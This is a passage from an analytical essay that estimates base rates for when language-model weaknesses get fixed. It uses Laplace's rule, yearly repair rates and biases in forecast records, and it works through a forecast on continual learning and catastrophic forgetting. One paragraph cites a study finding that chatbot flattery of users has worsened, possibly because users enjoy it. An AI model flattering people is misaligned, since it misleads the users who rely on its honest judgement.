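| Vitor: image prompts *not* fixed | June 2022 | June 2025 | Wrong | Does not apply | Changed architecture |
| Gao: models *cannot* combine facts without written steps | January 2023 | Start of 2026 | Does not apply | Wrong | Unknown |
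| Marcus: GPT-5 and GPT-6 *still* hallucinate | 2023 | Release of each model | Right | Right | None yet |

Under the practical reading, two of the nine forecasts of a fix (22%) came true. If results that rely on tools don't count for Gates's forecast, only one did. The number rises to four if a 20% error rate on everyday questions is low enough for Suleyman's forecast and Altman has to meet only the vaguer half of his promise, that hallucination would be in a "much, much better place". Under the strict reading, none of the five forecasts it applies to came true. The base rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 44%, even among people who agree on all the facts.

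Only one of the three forecasts that a weakness would last came true. Three forecasts are too few to show whether optimists or sceptics are more accurate when they commit to a date.

### Laplace's rule

A record of zero out of five does not mean that the next forecast is certain to fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to handle such small samples in the 18th century. Suppose that, before seeing any cases, a forecaster considers every possible success rate q between 0 and 1 equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the average of q, weighted by how well each value explains the record, is

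∫ q × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dq / ∫ qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dq = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The same assumption also gives a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

| Way of counting | Came true | Laplace's rule | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 5 | 1/7 = 14% | 0% to 46% |
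| Practical, without tools | 1 of 9 | 2/11 = 18% | 3% to 45% |
| Practical | 2 of 9 | 3/11 = 27% | 7% to 56% |
| Practical, lenient | 4 of 9 | 5/11 = 45% | 19% to 74% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the nine forecasts were independent. Four of the forecasts concern the same five image prompts and three concern hallucination, so the nine cover only four weaknesses. If each weakness gets equal weight, the practical rate is 31%, the average of 0% for altered pictures, 25% for image prompts, 100% for arithmetic and 0% for hallucination.

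### A yearly chance of repair

Alexander's three forecasts were about the same models and the same problem, but only the one with the longest deadline came true. A useful base rate must therefore depend on how much time a forecast allows. One way to get such a rate is to measure how long each weakness lasted, regardless of what people predicted.

The next table generally measures time from the first test or complaint described in the earlier sections. For altered pictures, it measures from 2013, when researchers first described the problem in modern networks. Copying counts as repaired from the date the transformer appeared. All the weaknesses marked "no" have shrunk.

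| Weakness | Clock starts | Repaired in practice | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying long strings | 1997 | 2017, changed architecture | 20 |
| Altered pictures | 2013 | No | 13 |
| Inputs longer than in training | 2015 | No | 11 |
| Cost of attention | 2018 | No | 8 |
| New combinations of known words | 2018 | 2022, chain of thought | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 2020 | 2023, tools | 3 |
| Chaining facts | 2022 | 2022, chain of thought | 1 |
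| Complicated image prompts | 2022 | No | 4 |
| Hallucination | 2022 | No | 4 |

Developers have fixed four of the nine limitations in practice, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/11, or 45%. Under the strict reading, only the fix for new combinations of words counts. Leaving out image prompts, that is one of eight, and the rule gives 20%.

The nine weaknesses lasted 68 years in total, during which there were four repairs. If every weakness has the same chance h of repair each year, the best estimate of h is 4/68, or 5.9%. The weakness survives one year with probability 1 − h and t years with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so

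chance of repair within t years = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

| Time allowed | All nine weaknesses | 95% range | The four since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 2% to 14% | 17% |
| 2 years | 11% | 3% to 27% | 31% |
| 5 years | 26% | 8% to 54% | 60% |
| 10 years | 45% | 15% to 79% | 84% |

The last column uses only arithmetic, chained facts, image prompts and hallucination, which together had two repairs in 12 years. Repairs may have become faster, since far more people and money now go into language models. But counting one fewer repair would halve the estimate, and counting one more would raise it by half.

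A constant yearly chance is also a doubtful assumption. Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) describes a Stanford University study of documented weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them, and three had worsened. This suggests that some weaknesses disappear quickly while others hardly change.

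An average of 16 months corresponds to a yearly chance of about 50%. Suppose that half of all weaknesses are of this quick kind and the other half never go away. A newly discovered weakness then has a 25% chance of repair in its first year. If it is still there after three years, it is probably not one of the quick ones. Only an eighth of those last that long, so the chance that this is one of them has fallen to

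(0.5 × 0.125) / (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5) = 11%

and its chance of repair in the fourth year is less than 6%. A forecaster should therefore ask how long people have already been trying to fix a weakness. The same promise deserves more trust a month after the discovery than three years later.

### How the sample misleads

People remember bold forecasts, especially those that failed badly. If 30 of 100 forecasts came true, and people still quote half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, a collector will find 35 failures and 3 successes and estimate the success rate at 8% instead of 30%. The estimate will be too high if the successful forecasters have the larger audience.

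Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found this kind of problem in a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI. About 70% came from three groups: the founders of the field, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger had interviewed. Muehlhauser suspected that these were the forecasts the collectors could find most easily. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists counted answers whether or not they were memorable. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

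Some famous forecasts may not be genuine. Carlini's example of a clear failure is a prediction attributed to Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. It comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky denied having said it and later called it made up. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

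A second problem is that one invention can repair several weaknesses. Chain of thought made language models better at combining words, chaining facts and doing arithmetic, although tools fixed arithmetic more reliably. If these three count as a single case, the record falls from four repairs in nine cases to two in seven, and Laplace's rule gives 33% instead of 45%. Even 33% could be too high if written steps cannot help with the next weakness. On the other hand, one new invention could remove several of today's weaknesses at once, which nobody could predict from a count of past cases.

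People also change the tests after the fact. Vitor conceded the image bet in 2025 but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models' restrictions and announced results without asking. Alexander agreed in *Open Thread 390* that this was bad behaviour and apologised. Sceptics have answered each success with a harder prompt. That is reasonable if their claim was always about the general ability, but in that case success on the old prompts could not have settled the question.

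Retesting only the questions that an older model failed can make a newer model look more improved than it is. In *My Bet*, Alexander took nine prompts that Gary Marcus had used to show the limits of GPT-2 and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right. He then tried six that the original GPT-3 had failed and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had written some of the prompts with Marcus, objected that someone who retests only the failures cannot notice anything that got worse. Marcus reports in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Davis tried the full set of their GPT-3 questions and found a much smaller improvement, with some new mistakes.

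Chance makes this bias worse, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has an even chance of getting any prompt right, and a critic collects the prompts it failed, the same model will get about half of them right on a second attempt without having improved. A fair comparison needs the prompts that the old model passed as well as those it failed, and several attempts at each.

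### "Earlier limits fell, so this one will"

Many forecasts of a quick repair rely on an argument from past successes. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Critics have repeatedly named things that neural networks could not do.
2. Later networks did them.
3. The new weakness is similar to the old ones.
4. The work that removed the old ones will continue.
5. So the new weakness will probably disappear too.

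Carlini makes a good case for the first two, pointing out that researchers have a poor record of saying what language models could never do, and that in several cases an existing model could already do it. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the Moon, but Carlini knows of no comparable law for language models, only of proposed limits that models later passed. Carlini offers to write a paper with anyone who can list tasks that people find trivial and no model will solve in the near future, but gives a probability of about 70% that models will have solved them after a year or two.

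That figure is far above the 11% to 31% that the yearly rates give for two years, but it applies to an easier case, in which the critic publishes a fixed list of tasks and developers can work on exactly those. Alexander's five image prompts were such a list. A model eventually passed all of them, but failures of the same general kind are still easy to produce.

Marcus disputes the second premise on these grounds. In his reply to Alexander, he argues that newer models fixed particular examples while the general problems remained. He offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would still find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Review of past predictions* (Marcus, 2025), he judged that his seven predictions about GPT-4 from December 2022 had largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still undecided. Marcus scored these himself, and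 a prediction that some failures will remain is much easier to satisfy than a prediction that a particular failure will remain. Alexander's evidence and Marcus's are compatible, because a model can solve most old examples and still fail on new ones.

The third premise is the weakest. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that neural networks won their famous victories in areas such as chess and Go, where everyone can tell what the right answer is. In car financing, a team of data scientists struggled even to decide what their system should predict. The essay adds that the barriers were once technical and are now partly social, so past victories are poor evidence about the next one. This is a good reason to be careful with forecasts about hiring or policing, but it applies less to the weaknesses in the table, most of which are technical.

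In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West call it a fallacy to treat rapid recent progress as proof that much greater progress must follow. The term dates to at least 1982, when a magazine article quoted by Muehlhauser applied it to people who took success with a simple system as the first step to an intelligent machine. One of Bergstrom and West's modern examples is the claim that language models can't do math yet but will get better. Models have since become very good at math, so the conclusion was true even if the inference was weak. Naming the fallacy therefore doesn't help a forecaster tell which weaknesses will last.

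Early critics could be right about the methods of their time and still give little guidance on what would come later. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI methods of the day largely correct. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That description fits neural networks fairly well, although today's run on conventional chips. Neural networks got past limits that the older approach still has. Dreyfus and Shannon were right under the strict reading, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that machines would never translate well.

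Carlini makes the best argument against the fourth premise. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the Moon, but funding was halved within a few years and the landings stopped in 1972. The cost of the largest language model training runs grew from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later, and Carlini warns that investors might lose patience. Bergstrom and West instead expect developers to run short of human-written text. Either event would delay many repairs at once, and a base rate from a period of rapidly growing budgets would not reflect that risk.

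### Signs that a weakness will last

The argument from past repairs would be more useful if a forecaster could tell in advance which weaknesses resemble the ones that disappeared. The table shows how five possible signs apply to the nine weaknesses and gives the number that developers have repaired in practice.

| Possible sign | Repaired, with the sign | Repaired, without it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof without a loophole | 1 of 1 | 3 of 8 |
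| Weak commercial demand | 1 of 2 | 3 of 7 |
| No automatic check of success | 0 of 2 | 4 of 7 |
| No cheap workaround | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| An opponent who looks for failures | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

**Proofs** are decisive under the strict reading but almost useless under the practical one. The proofs about copying and the perceptron still hold, but developers got past both limitations by building systems that the proofs did not cover. A proof that depends on an unproven assumption is less reliable even under the strict reading. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* described the transformer's worst properties as mathematical lower bounds, but the bound on attention assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's k-SAT algorithm refuted in October 2026.

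**Weak demand** has little support as an explanation for why limitations persist. There was no commercial demand for a network that could carry out "jump twice", yet language models learned to do it as a by-product of other improvements. Chatbots still hallucinate despite strong demand for accurate ones. Crovitz expected AI companies to fix hallucination because they sell to businesses and governments that insist on reliable answers, and Voss reports that a court fined lawyers more than $110,000 over 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations.

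Demand may matter more for limitations that customers do not clearly want fixed. Fortune (2023) reports that Altman told an audience in 2023 that there was a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy. Royle reports that Habib thought models would need some invention to propose new ideas. A clearer case is flattery, one of the three weaknesses that became worse in the Stanford study. Many users enjoy hearing that they are right, so a company may lose little by leaving the flattery unfixed. This one example does not prove that demand was the cause.

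**The lack of an automatic check** has somewhat better support as a sign that a weakness will last. A short program can tell whether a model copied a string or multiplied two numbers correctly, so developers can run millions of tests and use the results in training. People had to judge the image prompts, and they disagreed. Hallucination can only partly be checked automatically, because a program can check a birthday but not every claim in a long answer about this morning's news. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, sometimes even after it had published a correction. But only two weaknesses lack an automatic check, and three that software can easily measure have also lasted. If the four repairs had been distributed at random among the nine weaknesses, neither of the two without an automatic check would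 have been repaired 28% of the time.

**The lack of an easy workaround** separates the cases perfectly, but mainly because a workaround is easy to recognise after it has worked. To use this sign, a forecaster has to look for a method that already removes the failure in a small experiment, with drawbacks users would accept. Press and colleagues had such a method for chaining facts in 2022. A long list of proposed methods is not enough. Gwern, who judged the image bet, took the many alternatives to standard attention in 2023 as a sign that none of them solved the problem. Copying also had a series of announced solutions before the transformer.

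**An opponent** is the most useful sign in this record. People search for failures involving altered pictures, long inputs, image prompts and hallucination, and treat each failure as proof that the weakness remains. Developers have reduced all four weaknesses but fixed none of them. If repairs had been spread at random among the weaknesses in the record, they would have missed all four only 4% of the time, though one such result is less surprising when there are five signs to test. Deciding which weaknesses have opponents also takes some judgement, since people have hunted for arithmetic mistakes too.

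Applying Laplace's rule to each group gives a 17% chance that a weakness with an opponent has been repaired by now, and a 71% chance for a weakness without one. The real difference is probably smaller, because anyone who sorts these cases today already knows how they turned out. A forecaster can still use the difference to choose between the low and high ends of the yearly rates. For a weakness with a fixed test and a workaround that already works in the laboratory, 31% within two years is a better starting point than 11%, and may be too low. If a single new failure is enough to count the weakness as unrepaired, even 11% may be too high.

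## A worked forecast: learning after deployment

Most language models stop learning when their developers release them. A user can spend an afternoon teaching a chatbot a magazine's headline style, but the model's weights don't change. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called this "a huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, after spending probably more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. He compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Some researchers at AI companies have since forecast a solution within a year or two, while others don't expect one until the 2030s.

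### Weights, notes and long context

Continual learning means improving from experience over time while keeping useful earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for it, writes each step as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them, e for the new experience and U for the procedure that learns from it. In today's agents, θ normally stays fixed and only s changes. For example, an agent might save a note that a client dislikes exclamation marks, and the software around the model adds that note to the input next time. A long context works similarly, except that the model gets the earlier conversation instead of notes about it.

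Both methods have drawbacks. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement after condensing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for it. Keeping a full record avoids this problem, but it fills the context window and makes every later answer more expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in February 2026 that learning from the context resembles human learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term".

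### Why new training erases old skills

Developers could keep training a model on what its users tell it, but the model would then tend to lose skills it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores everything it learns in the same weights.

Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. It has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 1, 0), using the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). It now trains only on a new example, in which the input (0, 1, 1) should give −1. The output for that input is 0.5, so gradient descent lowers w₂ and w₃ equally until they add up to −1, which makes the weights (0.5, −0.25, −0.75). The new answer is right, but the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.25, because both answers depend on w₂.

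The weights (1, 0, −1) give both correct answers, and gradient descent finds weights that fit both if the old and new examples alternate. The failure therefore comes from the order of training, not a lack of capacity. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a small network that learned to add 1 to single digits, then lost that ability as it learned to add 2.

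Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, or by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. They can also freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a newsletter article from January 2026, says this works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

Such methods already help in narrow domains. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) applied continual learning to maintenance data from Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. Continual learning lowered cost indicators by more than 40% compared with other approaches. But a chatbot has thousands of skills it could lose, while a maintenance model has one well-defined task.

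### Continual backpropagation

In October 2026 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that catastrophic forgetting was "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton expects the cure to come from the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. Sequoia's summary of the interview gives no date for the cure. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

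Sutton and colleagues developed the algorithm for a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new after long training. Continual backpropagation trains the network as usual but also estimates how useful each hidden unit is from the size of its output and its outgoing weights. Every so often, it replaces a few of the least useful units. The new units start with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first they do not affect the network's answers.

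In their main experiments, published in Nature in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested this on a long series of image tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th task, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline.

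These experiments measured how well the network learned each new pair of objects, not whether it still recognised the old ones. Leaving the most useful units in place might also protect old skills, but the experiments do not show that. They also used networks far smaller than a language model, so they are weak evidence for Sutton's claim about forgetting.

### The forecasts so far

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline |
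|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even chance that AI learns any office job as well as a human does | 2032 |
| A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 | Even chance of the same | End of 2028 |
| Amodei | August 2025 | "not as difficult as it seems" | None |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | By January 2026 | "solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human level may take "another 5 to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 |
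| Amodei | February 2026 | "good chance" of solving it | February 2028 |
| Sutton | October 2026 | "totally curable" | None |

Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left and looks wrong, although people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying". In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the problem "has not been cracked yet", as Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. In October *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, still found that agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

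Some of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. One method Amodei mentioned in February was a longer context, which would leave the weights unchanged. He could therefore be right under the practical reading even if nobody solves catastrophic forgetting.

The probabilities are easier to compare as yearly rates. Patel's even chance within seven years is about 9% a year, and the *AI 2027* co-author's forecast is about 18%. Amodei also gave roughly even odds that, within one to three years, AI would match a human video editor with six months on the job, which is 21% a year over the full three years. The record of past repairs gave 6% a year for all nine weaknesses and 17% for the four found since 2020.

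The *AI 2027* co-author expects a sudden acceleration once AI systems automate AI research, rather than a constant rate. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build a human-like learner. That objection is weaker now that a Claude model has discovered the core of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which people had failed to find for decades. But a computer can check such an algorithm quickly, whereas finding out whether an agent keeps improving at a job takes months.

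Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is sceptical for other reasons. Google's Nested Learning design, from November 2025, combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly, to keep new information from overwriting old skills. The largest model Google built this way had 1.3 billion weights. Liu told the newsletter Transformer that the design was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Liu thinks a system that learns as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

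### What the benchmarks measure

A good score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that a system learned from them, because it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every system twice, once with its experience and once with a fresh start for each problem. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It can make up to 15 trial queries per question and earns more the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The main measure is

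gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (highest possible reward − reward without)

If a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. The best result was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. Systems designed to manage memory did worse. One of them, ACE, gained 8.6% and cost twice as much to run. Memory systems often stored false generalisations or kept outdated information. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates the weights.

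Newer models may do better. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable outperformed Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. But in late November, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only the original 12 systems.

The order of the tasks also affects what a benchmark can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences built so that solutions to early tasks were useful in later ones with sequences that did not guarantee this. Differences in how well memory designs picked up new knowledge were much clearer in the first kind. In the second kind, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made results worse.

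*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. All the models had frozen weights. The pass rate alone does not separate learning from general ability, so it is less useful here than the gain.

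### Can a model learn through its weights without forgetting?

The strictest of three possible forecasts is about whether an independent test will find, by 31 December 2028, that a publicly available language model has learned ten new skills in a row through changes to its weights. The model must learn the skills from ordinary use over at least 30 days. The testers then delete all notes and earlier conversations. To pass, the model must score at least 90% on each skill, after starting below 20%, and lose no more than one percentage point on a fixed set of 10,000 older questions. Any architecture counts, so no one has to decide whether the model is still a transformer.

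Learning after deployment is difficult because training on new material overwrites weights that old skills need. Weights that support both old and new skills probably exist, since large models already learn thousands of skills when they train on all the material together. The model also needs a method for identifying which user feedback is worth learning from.

The forecast starts from an 11% chance of a fix within two years, the rate for all nine past weaknesses. The faster rate since 2020 is a poor fit because researchers have been working on forgetting for 37 years.

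Several facts are reasons to raise the forecast. Software can measure forgetting automatically, mixing in old examples already helps, and there is no known proof that the problem is unsolvable. The fixed list of questions also stops an opponent from counting any single lost skill as a failure. But notes and long contexts already provide some of the benefit, and developers have good reasons to keep weights fixed. Users could teach a model harmful behaviour, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing.

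The probability is 15%. It should rise to about 40% if, during 2027, a model with at least 100 billion weights learns even three skills this way in a published test. It should fall to 7% if the only demonstrations by the end of 2027 are still with small models.

### Will the best gain on Continual Learning Bench reach 50%?

A forecast about a benchmark can allow any method and still have a clear answer. By 31 December 2028, will anyone publish an average gain of at least 50% on the six original tasks, over five runs?

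The limitation comes mostly from how agents are trained. They give too much weight to recent observations and cling to early mistakes, perhaps because developers have seldom trained them to use their own experience. *SCLATE* (2026) supports this explanation. After training with memory systems in place, the small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote richer notes, and its accuracy on new tasks in one benchmark rose by up to 11.8 percentage points.

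**Starting rate:** 31%, because the test is fixed and a simple method already achieves half the required gain.

One reason to expect higher scores is that the contests showed forecasters tend to underestimate them, and another is that the listed models date from the spring. But the best system learned almost nothing on three of the six tasks (poker, fixing a codebase and estimating patients' survival). If those three stay at zero, the other three would all have to reach 100% to bring the average to 50%. The organisers may also replace the tasks before any system reaches that average.

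The forecast probability is 50%. One run with a current model would justify raising it to 70% if the gain were above 35%, or lowering it to 35% if the gain were about 25%.

### Will an agent get better at a job over six months?

Employers may not care whether the weights change. By 31 December 2028, will an independent study in at least ten workplaces find that an AI agent with six months on the job does better work than a fresh copy of the same model? The copy gets the employer's original instructions but none of the agent's later notes or history. Reviewers compare the work without knowing which agent did it. The answer is yes if they prefer the experienced agent's work at least 70% of the time.

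Agents have trouble learning after deployment because they lose useful details, keep outdated ones and do not always use what they have saved. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes agents that become less reliable as their history grows, even though their answers still sound fluent and confident.

**Starting rate:** 31%, because notes and long contexts already work to some extent.

**Adjustments**

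Demand is strong, and a few bad days would not change the result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for caution. It tested five agents on series of machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through, agents that kept their experience from earlier problems led fresh copies by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and three of the five agents did no better than their fresh copies.

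A fresh agent can rediscover a good statistical method by running experiments, but it can't learn what a particular editor likes that way. Experience should therefore help more in many ordinary jobs than in Qin and colleagues' tests. For example, according to a sponsor's message in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the team behind Patel's show uses an agent that suggests edits and clips with the help of a file of Patel's preferences. Fifteen months earlier, Patel had said that such tools could not learn those preferences. However, an advertisement is weak evidence, and the editors still have their jobs.

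The forecast probability is 60%, the product of an 80% chance that agents will be good enough and a 75% chance that, if they are, somebody will publish a suitable study in time. Evidence that agents commonly get worse after several months would lower it to 35%. So would a stricter test, in which the agent has to match a human who has spent the same six months on the job. The stricter test is closer to what Patel and Amodei had in mind.

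### Two more weaknesses

The same steps work for other weaknesses. In 2025 Douglas and another Anthropic researcher, Trenton Bricken, expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Such an agent could do someone's taxes by going through their emails, collecting receipts and filling in the form. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do this for a small business by 2028. The best score Snorkel AI lists for OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks, is 44%, so Douglas and Bricken's forecast was probably too early.

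The other example is the image classifiers that fail when somebody slightly alters a picture.

| | Long computer tasks | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2028 | A system completes 90% of OSWorld 2.0 | A classifier gets 85% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under attack |
| Likely cause | Little practice data, and success is clear only at the end of a long task | Training relies on details that small changes can disrupt |
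| Starting rate | 31% | 11% |
| Signs | Strong demand, fixed test, no opponent | An opponent, and no new record from 2024 to July 2026 |
| Probability | 65% | 5% |
| What would change it | A best score below 60% at the end of 2027: down to 35% | A new record above 80%: up to 30% |

The forecast for computer tasks is well above its starting rate because the best score on the original OSWorld roughly tripled during 2025. The new tasks are longer, and some of the last few percent may be badly specified, so reaching 90% is far from certain. For altered pictures, the record would have to rise by almost ten percentage points in just over two years.
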